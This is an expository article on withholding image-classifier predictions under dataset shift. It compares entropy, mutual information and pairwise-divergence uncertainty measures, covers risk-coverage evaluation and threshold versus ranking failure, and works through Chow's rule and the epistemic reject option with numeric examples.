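# Entropy, mutual information and combined uncertainty as grounds for withholding an image classifier's prediction under dataset shift

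## Withholding a prediction, and how a rejection rule is judged

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as healthy or diseased retinas. Most current classifiers are neural networks. The network computes one raw number per class, a function called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the prediction. This procedure has no "don't know" option, so the network returns a class even for an image it cannot recognize, and often gives that class a high probability. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on a thousand images held out of training. The network classified 92.4% of them correctly, but its average probability for the predicted class was 98.1%.

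Classification with a reject option, also known as selective classification, adds a decision about whether to give or withhold each prediction. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, date the idea back to at least 1970. When a prediction is withheld, the image usually goes to a human expert. In a hospital, a doctor reads the doubtful cases while the classifier handles the rest. Doubtful cases can also go to a slower, more accurate model.

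Withholding a prediction differs from lowering the threshold for a positive one. A system that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease can avoid missing sick patients if its operators lower the probability at which it labels an image diseased. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) points out that more people then automatically receive a positive result. Referral instead sends the doubtful cases to a human reader without an automatic result. On one of the study's datasets, referral kept accuracy and specificity (the share of healthy eyes that the system clears) much higher among the accepted cases than a threshold low enough to miss nobody did, but someone has to spend time reading the referred images.

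The system computes a number for each image, the rejection signal, and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to withhold the prediction. The simplest signal is the maximum probability, which is the probability the network gives to its predicted class. Predictive entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread over all the classes. Mutual information measures how much several models disagree about the same image. Some systems combine several signals into one.

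Hendrickx and colleagues separate two reasons for withholding a prediction. Ambiguity rejection covers images in a region where the model cannot recover the right answer, for instance because two classes overlap there. Novelty rejection covers images unlike anything in the training data. They also warn that a standard classifier learns how classes depend on images but little about which images are common, so its probabilities are a poor guide to novelty. This matters for every signal computed from a classifier's output. Many people try to address the problem by measuring disagreement among models. They hope, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) state in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that uncertainty from lack of knowledge should peak on unfamiliar inputs.

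### Kinds of dataset shift

Novelty is one of several kinds of dataset shift, which is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on.

The benchmark CIFAR-10C imitates image degradation by using algorithms to corrupt the CIFAR-10 test photographs at five levels of severity. The correct labels don't change, so a photograph of a cat is still labelled "cat" under heavy noise.

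Dataset shift can occur when images come from a new source. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue, some of it cancerous, from several hospitals. Researchers train a classifier on images from some hospitals and test it on images from others, where the laboratory stains its slides differently. A new scanner also changes how images look. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this acquisition shift and describes it as one of the most notorious kinds of dataset shift in medicine.

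The proportion of images in each class can change even when the images themselves look much the same. In the breast screening data used in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023), 2.5% of the images from the reference scanner showed cancer, compared with 1.8% from two of the other scanners. That gap is small, but it can be far larger when developers train a model on a collection deliberately enriched with disease and then deploy it on the general public.

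Finally, an image can belong to a class that the classifier never saw. A CIFAR-10 network has ten answers to choose from, and if it meets a picture from CIFAR-100, a collection with other categories, all ten are wrong. (Terminology is a trap here. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, call this "label shift", a name that many other authors give to a changed class mix.)

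Shifts in real deployments rarely fit neatly into these categories. *The silent trial* describes a model for kidney images whose performance dropped steeply when its developers ran it in the clinic without acting on its output. The new patients were younger (35 weeks old on average, compared with 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different even after identical preprocessing. The developers suspected that all three changes contributed to the drop.

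No rejection signal can detect a further kind of shift, in which the correct label changes but the image does not. If a second hospital grades disease by different rules, the same image has a different correct label there, but the classifier computes the same number from it.

### Measuring a rejection rule

Let s(x) be the rejection signal for image x, with higher values meaning a less reliable prediction, and let τ be the threshold. The rule, or selector, accepts the prediction if s(x) ≤ τ and withholds it otherwise. Papers that use a confidence score reverse the inequality, which gives an equivalent rule.

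Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 100 of them wrong. The selector accepts 800 predictions, and 20 of those are errors.

| | Accepted | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Wrong prediction | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of images on which the classifier gives its prediction, and selective risk is the error rate among those predictions. If a classifier gives predictions for 800 of 1,000 images and 20 of them are wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2.5%, compared with a 10% error rate if it answered every time. If the classifier withholds every prediction, selective risk is undefined and should not be recorded as zero.

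Two more rates treat correct predictions and errors separately. The correct-acceptance rate is the share of correct predictions that are accepted, here 780 of 900, or 86.7%. The error-rejection rate is the share of errors that are withheld, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) uses both rates and chooses its thresholds to maximize their sum. Youden's index, which comes from medical testing, is this sum minus 100 points, here 66.7. Withholding 200 images at random would on average accept 80% of the correct predictions and withhold 20% of the errors, for an index of 0. Random withholding averages an index of 0 at any other coverage too, which makes it a convenient baseline.

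All these figures belong to one threshold. Sliding the threshold from strict to lenient traces the risk-coverage curve, with coverage on one axis and selective risk on the other. Gogulapati's network made 708 errors on 10,000 test photographs, and with entropy as the signal its curve ran through these points:

| Coverage | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 0.16% | 0.61% | 1.23% | 3.12% | 7.08% |

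The area under this curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. It is the average, over every k from 1 to N, of the error rate among the k most trusted of the N images.

AURC is the most common summary, but it gives too much weight to errors on the most trusted images, as *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) explains. With 1,000 images, an error in first place counts in every average, including the early ones taken over only a few images, so it adds almost eleven times as much to the area as an error in 500th place. The paper's replacement divides the number of accepted errors by all the images instead of the accepted ones (20 of 1,000 in the example, or 2%). Under that measure, the error in first place weighs about twice as much as the one in 500th. In a comparison of 13 scoring methods, the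 new measure substantially changed their ranking on five of six datasets.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher rejection signal than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.923 in Gogulapati's test. AUROC does not depend on how often the classifier errs, so two systems with equal AUROC can differ greatly in selective risk.

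Many papers compute AUROC for another pair of groups, unfamiliar images against familiar ones. They often also report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, which is the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of the unfamiliar ones. A lower rate is better. Neither metric measures how well a signal detects the classifier's errors. Liang and colleagues observe that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would let through every mistake the classifier makes on familiar ones. Which signal is best in theory also depends on whether it has to detect unfamiliar images or errors.

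### Ranking failure and threshold failure

Practitioners usually set the threshold by computing the signal on a small labelled calibration set, choosing a value that meets a target for coverage or risk, and keeping it fixed. Gogulapati did this with a statistical safety margin and a target of at most 5% error. With entropy and 1,000 calibration images, the rule accepted predictions for 8,482 of the 10,000 test photographs, and 174 of those predictions were wrong, a selective risk of 2.05%. It accepted 89.4% of the correct predictions and withheld 75.4% of the errors, for a Youden's index of 64.8. The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same population as the calibration images, and Gogulapati states that it does not extend to shifted data.

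If a new camera raises the signal by the same amount for all 1,000 images, their order stays the same, but the old threshold may now withhold 600 of them. If the camera lowers every signal instead, the rule may accept all 1,000, including the errors. This is threshold failure, in which the signal still separates errors from correct predictions but the threshold is in the wrong place. Moving the threshold by the same amount as the signal fully restores the old performance.

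Ranking failure is worse. Suppose the new camera scrambles the uncertainty ranking, so that the 800 accepted predictions contain 80 errors. Coverage is still 80% and looks normal on a dashboard, but selective risk returns to 10% and Youden's index is 0. If the ranking is entirely random, no other threshold will do better.

AURC and AUROC depend only on the order of the images, so they can reveal ranking failure but not threshold failure. The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate has the same limitation. Although it refers to a single threshold, the evaluator finds that threshold using labels for the new data, whereas a deployed system must use one set before deployment.

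Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selector's ranking error at a given coverage. It is the classifier's average chance of being right on the images it is most likely to get right, minus its average chance of being right on the images the selector accepts. A perfect ordering of the 1,000 images would put all 900 correct predictions first, so at 80% coverage it would accept no errors. The paper also shows that a popular remedy, calibration that stretches or squeezes the scores so that 90% confidence means right nine times in ten, does little for the ranking because it rarely changes the order.

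Both failures occur in practice. Roschewitz and colleagues give the clearest example of a threshold that stopped fitting, although their threshold separates cancer from no cancer and isn't used to withhold predictions. They set it on images from one mammography scanner so that the model's sensitivity equalled its specificity. On images from another manufacturer's scanner in another country, the model's AUROC held up, but its Youden's index was only 29.5 points. They then mapped the new scanner's scores onto the distribution of the old ones, which left the ranking essentially unchanged and raised the index to 65.1. About 250 unlabelled cases were enough for this mapping.

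On two more scanners in the same study, the balance between sensitivity and specificity also shifted substantially, but Youden's index changed by no more than half a point with the correction, because one rate rose about as much as the other fell. A report of threshold transfer should therefore give both rates, or coverage and selective risk, alongside the index.

To test for ranking failure, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) measured the accuracy of accepted predictions at each level of coverage, on CIFAR-10C and on images from the unseen Camelyon17 hospital. As the shift grew more severe, that accuracy fell further below what a perfect ordering would achieve, because the images left after withholding the least trusted were no longer the easy ones.

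Correcting a threshold does not always improve accuracy much. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a signal for whether a video model has watched enough to answer a question. On new data, the signal ranked cases moderately well, with AUROC between 0.65 and 0.76, but the old threshold classified almost every case as ready. On the data where the share of ready cases had changed, even the best possible threshold was less than three percentage points more accurate than always answering "not ready".

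A threshold can also become unsuitable when the signal behaves as before. Suppose the errors among the 1,000 images rise from 100 to 300, while the correct-acceptance and error-rejection rates stay at 86.7% and 80%. The rule now accepts about 607 correct predictions and 60 wrong ones, so selective risk rises from 2.5% to 9% with no change in AUROC. A threshold chosen to keep errors under 5% of accepted predictions no longer does so, only because the classifier has become less accurate.

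Much of the literature does not test for this. Hendrickx and colleagues note that standard evaluation assumes the test data are representative of the data encountered in use. Liang and colleagues study shift but, like most earlier work, do not address how to build the calibration set. *SIEVES* (2026), on systems that answer questions about images, is an exception. It sets one threshold per method on 3,695 held-out examples and applies it unchanged to five other datasets. The scores transferred in many settings, but the test did not establish that the error rate stays under control.

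Operators who have no labels for the new images can still monitor coverage. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) computes a bound on coverage that should hold for familiar data, and treats a breach as a sign of shift. This method would detect the shift from the camera that raised the number of withheld images from 200 to 600, but not from the one that scrambled the order of the uncertainty scores and left coverage at 80%.

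## How entropy and mutual information are computed, and what each can see

One network's probabilities are enough to compute the maximum probability and the entropy. Mutual information requires several predictions for the same image, and producing them accounts for most of the computation.

### Obtaining several predictions

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles as a way to estimate uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). An engineer trains several networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and averages their probabilities. The networks reach different solutions, which tend to agree on images like those in the training data but can differ more on other images. Ensembles of five are common, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond that. Five networks need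 five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times the storage.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on a few of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on and run the same image through the network many times, so that each pass gives slightly different probabilities. They show that this approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all the parameter settings that are plausible given the training data. Training takes no more computation than usual, but every prediction requires many passes.

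Below, a "member" is either one network of an ensemble or one dropout pass.

### From the members to the two scores

Suppose there are M members, and member m gives class c the probability p_m(c). The computation has four steps.

1. Average the members' probabilities: p̄(c) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(c). The class with the highest average becomes the prediction.
2. Compute the predictive entropy, which is the entropy of that average: H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄(c) ln p̄(c).
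3. Compute each member's own entropy and take the mean: (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m). This is the average entropy.
4. Subtract the average entropy from the predictive entropy. The difference is the mutual information, I.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln C, when C classes share it equally. That maximum is 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten.

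The subtraction in step 4 measures disagreement, although this isn't obvious from the formula. The link is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p(c) ln [p(c)/q(c)], which measures how far a distribution p lies from a distribution q. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Because p̄ is the mean of the members, it can be replaced by that mean where it stands outside the logarithm:

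H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄(c) ln p̄(c) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_c p_m(c) ln p̄(c)

Subtracting the average entropy, −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_c p_m(c) ln p_m(c), gives

I = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_c p_m(c) ln [p_m(c)/p̄(c)] = (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m‖p̄)

Mutual information is therefore the average divergence of the members' predictions from their mean prediction. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all members give the same probabilities, even if those probabilities are wrong.

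Mutual information also cannot exceed ln M, where M is the number of ensemble members. The average p̄(c) is at least p_m(c)/M, so the ratio p_m(c)/p̄(c) inside the logarithm is at most M. With five networks and a thousand classes, mutual information is at most ln 5 ≈ 1.609 nats, while predictive entropy can reach ln 1000 ≈ 6.908 nats.

### Four inputs

For a two-class problem with four ensemble members, the table gives the probability each member assigns to class A and the resulting scores in nats.

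| Input | Members' probabilities for A | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Confident split | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Mild split | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| Confident agreement | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The undecided, confident-split and mild-split inputs have the same average probability, 0.5, so they have the same predictive entropy. Their mutual information differs, but the undecided input gets the lowest possible score. A selector that used mutual information alone would accept that prediction before almost any other, even though the classifier gives both classes equal probability.

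If all four members confidently predict class A but the image belongs to class B, both scores are as low as they would be for a correct prediction. The scores are computed only from the members' probabilities, which are the same in both cases, so neither measure can distinguish a confident error shared by all the members from a correct prediction.

### With two classes, entropy and maximum probability give the same ranking

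Many medical classifiers have only two classes, such as cancer and no cancer. For these classifiers, predictive entropy gives no information beyond the maximum probability if both are computed from the same averaged prediction.

Let q be the larger of the two averaged probabilities, so q lies between 0.5 and 1. The entropy is h(q) = −q ln q − (1−q) ln(1−q), and its derivative is ln[(1−q)/q]. The derivative is negative for every q above 0.5, so entropy falls strictly as q rises. Sorting images from high entropy to low therefore gives the same order as sorting them from low q to high.

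With two classes, entropy and maximum probability have the same AUROC and the same risk-coverage curve when they are computed from the same predicted probabilities. Each entropy threshold also corresponds to a maximum-probability threshold. For example, accepting a prediction when its entropy is at most 0.500 nats is the same rule as accepting it when its maximum probability is at least 0.80. This correspondence doesn't depend on the data, so the two rules accept the same images under dataset shift too. If a two-class study reports that entropy performed better than maximum probability, the difference must come from something else, such as computing one from the ensemble and the other from a single network, or choosing the thresholds differently. Mutual information depends on more than the ensemble's average prediction, so it can rank images differently even with two classes.

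With three classes, entropy and maximum probability no longer always rank predictions in the same order. For example, an averaged prediction of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) has a higher maximum probability than one of (0.55, 0.45, 0), but it also has higher entropy, at 0.950 nats against 0.688. A selector using entropy therefore withholds the first prediction before the second, while one using maximum probability does the reverse.

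If all mistakes are equally bad, maximum probability ranks these two predictions better, because the first is wrong 40% of the time and the second 45%, taking the probabilities at face value. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, prove more generally that the best order for rejection sorts predictions by their expected loss. The model's own estimate of that loss is a measure of total uncertainty. This measure is 1 minus the maximum averaged probability if the loss counts errors, and predictive entropy if the loss is logarithmic, which penalizes a low probability for the true class. Mutual information covers only the part of the logarithmic loss that a better-informed model would avoid, which is why it doesn't lead to the coin toss being rejected.

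Hofman and colleagues confirmed the result with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on tabular forest-cover data. Matching the signal to the loss mattered most when the loss counted errors. They expect matching to make little difference on CIFAR-10, where the uncertainty about a photograph usually involves only a few of the ten classes. The proof assumes that the ensemble members' probabilities are the best available guide to the truth. Dataset shift can make those probabilities a poor guide, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that total uncertainty will rank errors best on shifted data.

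### Objections to the names "aleatoric" and "epistemic"

Researchers commonly interpret average entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguous images, and mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the arithmetic but reject this interpretation. They list properties that a measure of each kind of uncertainty should have and check whether average entropy and mutual information have them.

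A measure of ignorance should be highest when nothing is known about the class probabilities. Statisticians often represent that state by spreading belief evenly over every probability of class A from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to an infinite ensemble whose predictions are spread evenly over that range. Mutual information is then only 0.193 nats, and average entropy is 0.5. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.693 when half the members give class A a probability of 0 and half give it 1. That ensemble excludes every probability in between, so it represents less ignorance than the even spread. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses rather than ignorance.

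They also argue that the score shouldn't change when all the members' predictions shift by the same amount. But if the mild split shifts up by 0.2, so that two members give 0.9 and two give 0.5, mutual information rises from 0.082 to 0.102 nats, even though the members are no further apart and the average prediction is more confident.

Mutual information cannot fall when the members spread out around an unchanged average. It equals the predictive entropy minus the members' average entropy, and because entropy is concave, this spreading can only lower the average entropy while the predictive entropy stays the same. In the table, mutual information rises from 0 to 0.082 to 0.637 as the members move apart. The paper's objection that mutual information can fail to grow in this case is therefore incorrect, though both *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient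 Norms* (2026) and Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, repeat it. The related objection to predictive entropy is correct, since predictive entropy stays at 0.693 throughout.

Average entropy is meant to estimate how ambiguous an image is, but it is calculated from the members' predicted probabilities, which are unreliable when the members have learned little. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on growing shares of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 100%. Average entropy started high and fell as the training data grew, although more training data cannot make a photograph less ambiguous. In another experiment they shrank the images to as little as 3 by 3 pixels. Average entropy rose, but mutual information stayed low and nearly flat even as accuracy fell sharply. Because they shrank the training and test images alike, this experiment doesn't predict how mutual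 information changes when only the new images are degraded.

They also doubt that total uncertainty is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, however ambiguous the images are.

These objections matter less for choosing which predictions to reject than for explaining the model's uncertainty. A selector uses only the order of the images, so a score with a misleading name can still put the errors last. Because of the objections, though, low mutual information can't be taken to mean that the model knows enough about an image. The members may share the same vague answer, as with the undecided input, or the same mistake.

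Some researchers prefer to measure disagreement by the variance of the members' probabilities for each class. The variance is 0.04 for the mild split and stays at 0.04 when the probabilities move to 0.9 and 0.5, so it avoids the problem with position. However, Toure and Stephens point out that variance shrinks for classes whose probability is close to 0, which hides disagreement about rare classes. In a screening program, the rare class is usually the one that matters. If two members give a rare disease a probability of 0.01 and two give it 0.05, the variance is a hundredth of its value for the mild split, while mutual information is about an eleventh.

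The entropy decomposition remains in wide use. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) still describes entropy-based measures as a popular choice.

### Comparing the members in pairs

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, trace the problem to using the average as the reference point. Mutual information measures how far each member lies from p̄, as if p̄ were the truth. But any member could be the correct one, and there may be no plausible model that gives the averaged probabilities. In the confident split, two members are nearly certain of A and two are nearly certain of B, so no member gives the average of 0.5.

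Their alternative compares every member with every other and takes the mean:

K = (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j KL(p_i‖p_j)

K equals the mutual information plus a second term, the mean divergence from the average to each member, (1/M) Σ_j KL(p̄‖p_j). It is therefore never smaller than the mutual information. Adding K to the average entropy gives a new measure of total uncertainty, called the pairwise total below. For the four inputs, in nats:

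| Input | Mutual information | Pairwise divergence K | Predictive entropy | Pairwise total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mild split | 0.082 | 0.169 | 0.693 | 0.780 |
| Confident split | 0.637 | 2.252 | 0.693 | 2.308 |
| Confident agreement | 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

The pairwise total separates the three inputs that predictive entropy scores equally, and unlike mutual information it doesn't give the coin toss the lowest score. It is less clear whether separating them helps. The averaged prediction implies a 50% chance of error for all three, so scoring them equally is reasonable. Ranking the confident split highest helps only if strong disagreement is a sign that the average itself is wrong, which is plausible for unfamiliar images but has to be tested. Confident agreement still scores as low as before.

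The new measure, K, is also less stable and has no upper limit. When the confident split changes from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.9999 and 0.0001, mutual information rises only from 0.637 to 0.692, while K doubles from 2.25 to 4.60. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that one member with a near-zero probability for some class can dominate the score, and that this gets worse under shift. A threshold on K could therefore become unsuitable if the members' probabilities merely moved closer to 0 and 1 on new images. Replacing the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version with an upper limit, removes the instability but makes the score less sensitive.

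### One cross-entropy behind all the measures

A later paper from the same group puts these measures into one framework. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, start from the quantity that one would ideally compute, the cross-entropy between the model that makes the prediction and the true model:

CE(p; p*) = −Σ_c p(c) ln p*(c) = H(p) + KL(p‖p*)

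Here p denotes the predicting model's probabilities and p* the true ones. The first term is the uncertainty in the prediction, and the second is the extra uncertainty from not using the true model. Nobody knows p*, so every practical measure needs a substitute for it.

If the averaged ensemble both makes the prediction and substitutes for the truth, the KL term is zero, leaving predictive entropy. If the average makes the prediction and each member in turn substitutes for the truth, the result is the pairwise total. If one chosen network makes the prediction, its probabilities replace p. Three choices of predicting model and three substitutes for the truth give nine combinations, some of which have the same total.

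Using predictive entropy to measure uncertainty means assuming that the ensemble's average prediction is correct. This assumption is usually close enough to true on familiar images, but it is doubtful under dataset shift.

The framework also has a practical consequence, which is that the signal should match the model that makes the predictions. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this with ensembles of ten networks on four image collections, without any shift. They measured the accuracy of the accepted predictions, averaged over coverages from 50% to 100%. When the whole ensemble made the predictions, the results were:

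| Signal | Average accuracy of accepted predictions |
|---|---|
| Pairwise total | 90.30% |
| Predictive entropy | 90.23% |
| Average entropy | 90.11% |
| Mutual information | 90.07% |
| Entropy of one member only | 89.20% |
| Baseline | 83.02% |

The four signals that use the whole ensemble are within a quarter of a point of one another. Taking the entropy from one member while the ensemble predicts performs a full point worse. On unshifted data like these, using a mismatched signal can therefore hurt performance more than the choice between entropy and mutual information.

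The near-tie fits an observation by Mucsányi and colleagues, cited in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty correlate strongly in image classification. Schweighofer and colleagues found that many of their measures ranked CIFAR-10 test photographs in nearly the same order. But most of the correlations between rankings were much weaker for images from LSUN, a collection of scenes that the networks had not trained on. Two signals that look interchangeable on familiar data may therefore lead to withholding predictions for different images after a shift.

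### How the source of the members limits every formula

All these formulas use only the members' probabilities, so none of them will show a difference on an image where the members cannot differ.

The limit is strictest when only the last layers vary. Many systems save computation by sharing one large network, the backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Dropout or several small output heads act only on those features. Suppose the backbone maps a blurred, diseased retina to the same features as a healthy one. Each head then gives the same probabilities for both images, as does each dropout pass if the masks are the same. The entropy, mutual information and pairwise divergence are therefore also the same for both images. Separately trained networks learn their own features, so some of them may distinguish the two retinas.

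Schweighofer and colleagues (2023) showed the effect by using each signal to distinguish ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a large thousand-class collection, from those in ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that fool standard networks. The table gives the AUROC for ensembles that vary only the last layer and for ensembles of whole networks.

| Signal | Last layer only | Whole networks |
|---|---|---|
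| Predictive entropy | 0.819 | 0.887 |
| Mutual information | 0.694 | 0.890 |
| Pairwise divergence K | 0.813 | 0.880 |

Mutual information did much worse than entropy with last-layer members and slightly better than entropy with whole networks. In the last-layer ensemble, the pairwise measure recovered most of the loss but still didn't beat entropy, and no signal came close to the whole networks. The whole networks were different pretrained models and may have been better classifiers to begin with, which could explain part of the gap. The test also measured how well a signal identifies difficult photographs, not how well it ranks errors.

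Dropout throughout the network lies between the two. It changes the features from pass to pass, but Gillis and Trappenberg explain that all the passes stay close to one trained solution, whereas separate training runs reach different ones. Dropout therefore tends to understate uncertainty far from the training data. In the first version of their 2024 paper, Schweighofer and colleagues found that averaging a deep ensemble improved on its individual networks on every dataset, while averaging dropout passes gave about the same accuracy as running the network once with dropout off. They also found that the best signal for deep ensembles depended on which model made the predictions, whereas the best signals for dropout compared the ordinary network with the dropout passes, whichever model predicted.

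The way the members are produced also affects the size of the uncertainty scores. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to separate tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. Their deep ensemble had higher average entropy and higher mutual information on the polygons. With a Laplace approximation, which draws its members from the neighbourhood of one trained network, almost all of the increase was in mutual information, and total uncertainty was about five times as high. With dropout, the share of units switched off directly affects the scores. An engineer who changes that share, or replaces dropout with an ensemble, has to choose the threshold again even if the images haven't changed.

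Separate training doesn't prevent shared errors either. If every cancer slide in the training data has a darker stain, all the networks may learn to rely on the stain. They can then all give "cancer" a probability of 0.99 on a healthy slide from a hospital that stains everything darker.

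## Photographs labelled by fifty people: which uncertainty should decide

Most image collections give each photograph a single label, which is enough to count a classifier's errors but not to show whether a better classifier would have avoided them. CIFAR-10H provides labels from about fifty people for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. The share of people who chose each class estimates the true class probabilities. If 45 of 50 people label a photograph "cat" and five label it "dog", even the best possible classifier will disagree with about one in ten of its labels.

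With these labels, researchers can split a classifier's expected loss on an image into two parts. One part is the loss that even the best possible classifier would have, because the image is ambiguous. The rest is the regret. A selector could withhold predictions with high total loss or only those with high regret, and the two policies can lead to opposite decisions about the same photograph.

### Chow's rule and the epistemic reject option

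C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. It assigns a loss ε to withholding a prediction and accepts a prediction if its expected loss is at most ε. If an error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of 0.2, the rule withholds every prediction with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. This minimises the expected total loss because the total is a sum over images, so each image can be decided separately. A designer who fixes the coverage or the selective risk instead of ε ranks the images in the same order but uses a different threshold.

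Chow assumed that the true class probabilities are known, but a network trained on limited data can only estimate them. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) proposes a rule that withholds a prediction only when the error in these estimates adds too much to the expected loss. For an image x, let T(x) be the classifier's expected loss and A(x) the expected loss of the best possible classifier. The regret is E(x) = T(x) − A(x). Chow's rule withholds a prediction when T(x) exceeds a threshold, whereas the epistemic reject option does so when E(x) exceeds one. The new rule assigns a fixed loss δ to withholding and counts only the regret as the loss for an accepted prediction.

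This rule is provably optimal. The best possible classifier's loss doesn't depend on what the learned classifier predicts, so subtracting it doesn't change which prediction is best. For each image, accepting the prediction then incurs a loss of E(x) and withholding it incurs a loss of δ, so accepting gives the lower loss whenever E(x) is below δ.

Suppose a photograph is so ambiguous that people split evenly between "cat" and "dog", and the classifier has learned this. Chow's rule withholds the prediction if the penalty for withholding is below 0.5, while the epistemic rule accepts it. Which rule is better depends on what happens to the withheld image. Referring it to an expert who sees only the same photograph gains nothing, because the expert can't beat the best possible classifier. If the alternative is a further test or a harmless default, a high chance of error is enough reason to withhold.

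Franc and Paplham tested their rule only on simulated data, fitting curves to noisy points. The rule gave the lowest regret at every size of training set. With few training points, total uncertainty worked almost as well, because most of it came from lack of knowledge.

### Mutual information as an estimate of regret

Regret depends on the loss. Let p be the true class probabilities and q the predicted ones. Under log loss, the expected loss is

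H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where the entropy H(p) is the unavoidable part and the divergence is the regret. If the loss counts errors, the unavoidable part is 1 minus the true probability of the most likely class. The regret is that class's true probability minus the true probability of the predicted class.

The two losses can give different regrets for the same photograph. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the network gives it 0.55, the regret is 0.29 nats under log loss. The regret is zero under a loss that counts errors, because the network still predicts the most likely class.

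A deployed system has no access to p, so it has to estimate the regret. A Bayesian classifier does this by computing the regret as if each plausible model were true, then averaging. If the prediction is the members' average p̄, the average regret under log loss is (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m‖p̄), which is the mutual information. The equality holds for a Bayesian classifier whose members represent the plausible models in the right proportions, a condition that five separately trained networks only approximate.

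Franc and Paplham can use this derivation to answer Wimmer and colleagues' objection that mutual information fails the requirements for a measure of ignorance. Mutual information can fail those requirements and still be the best signal for a defined task, which here is keeping log-loss regret low.

If the loss counts errors, the same reasoning leads to a different signal, which is the mean of the members' highest probabilities minus the highest averaged probability. In the earlier table of four inputs, this signal is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49 for the confident split and 0.20 for the mild split. It is zero whenever all members predict the same class, even if one gives that class 0.6 and another 0.9.

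### When both risk and regret have a limit

An operator may want to limit both the error rate and the share of errors that a better classifier would have avoided. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, look for the selector with the greatest coverage that keeps selective risk at or below r and the average regret on accepted images at or below γ. They prove that the best selector accepts image x when

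(1 − λ) A(x) + λ E(x) ≤ τ, with λ between 1/2 and 1.

At λ = 1/2 the left side is half the total expected loss, which gives Chow's rule. At λ = 1 only the regret remains, which gives the epistemic reject option.

The proof first takes the best selector's coverage as given, which turns the limits on averages over accepted images into limits on totals. Each limit then gets a price (a Lagrange multiplier), ν_r per unit of loss and ν_γ per unit of regret. Accepting an image gains one unit of coverage and costs ν_r T(x) + ν_γ E(x), so the selector accepts when this cost is below 1. Substituting T = A + E gives

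ν_r A(x) + (ν_r + ν_γ) E(x) < 1.

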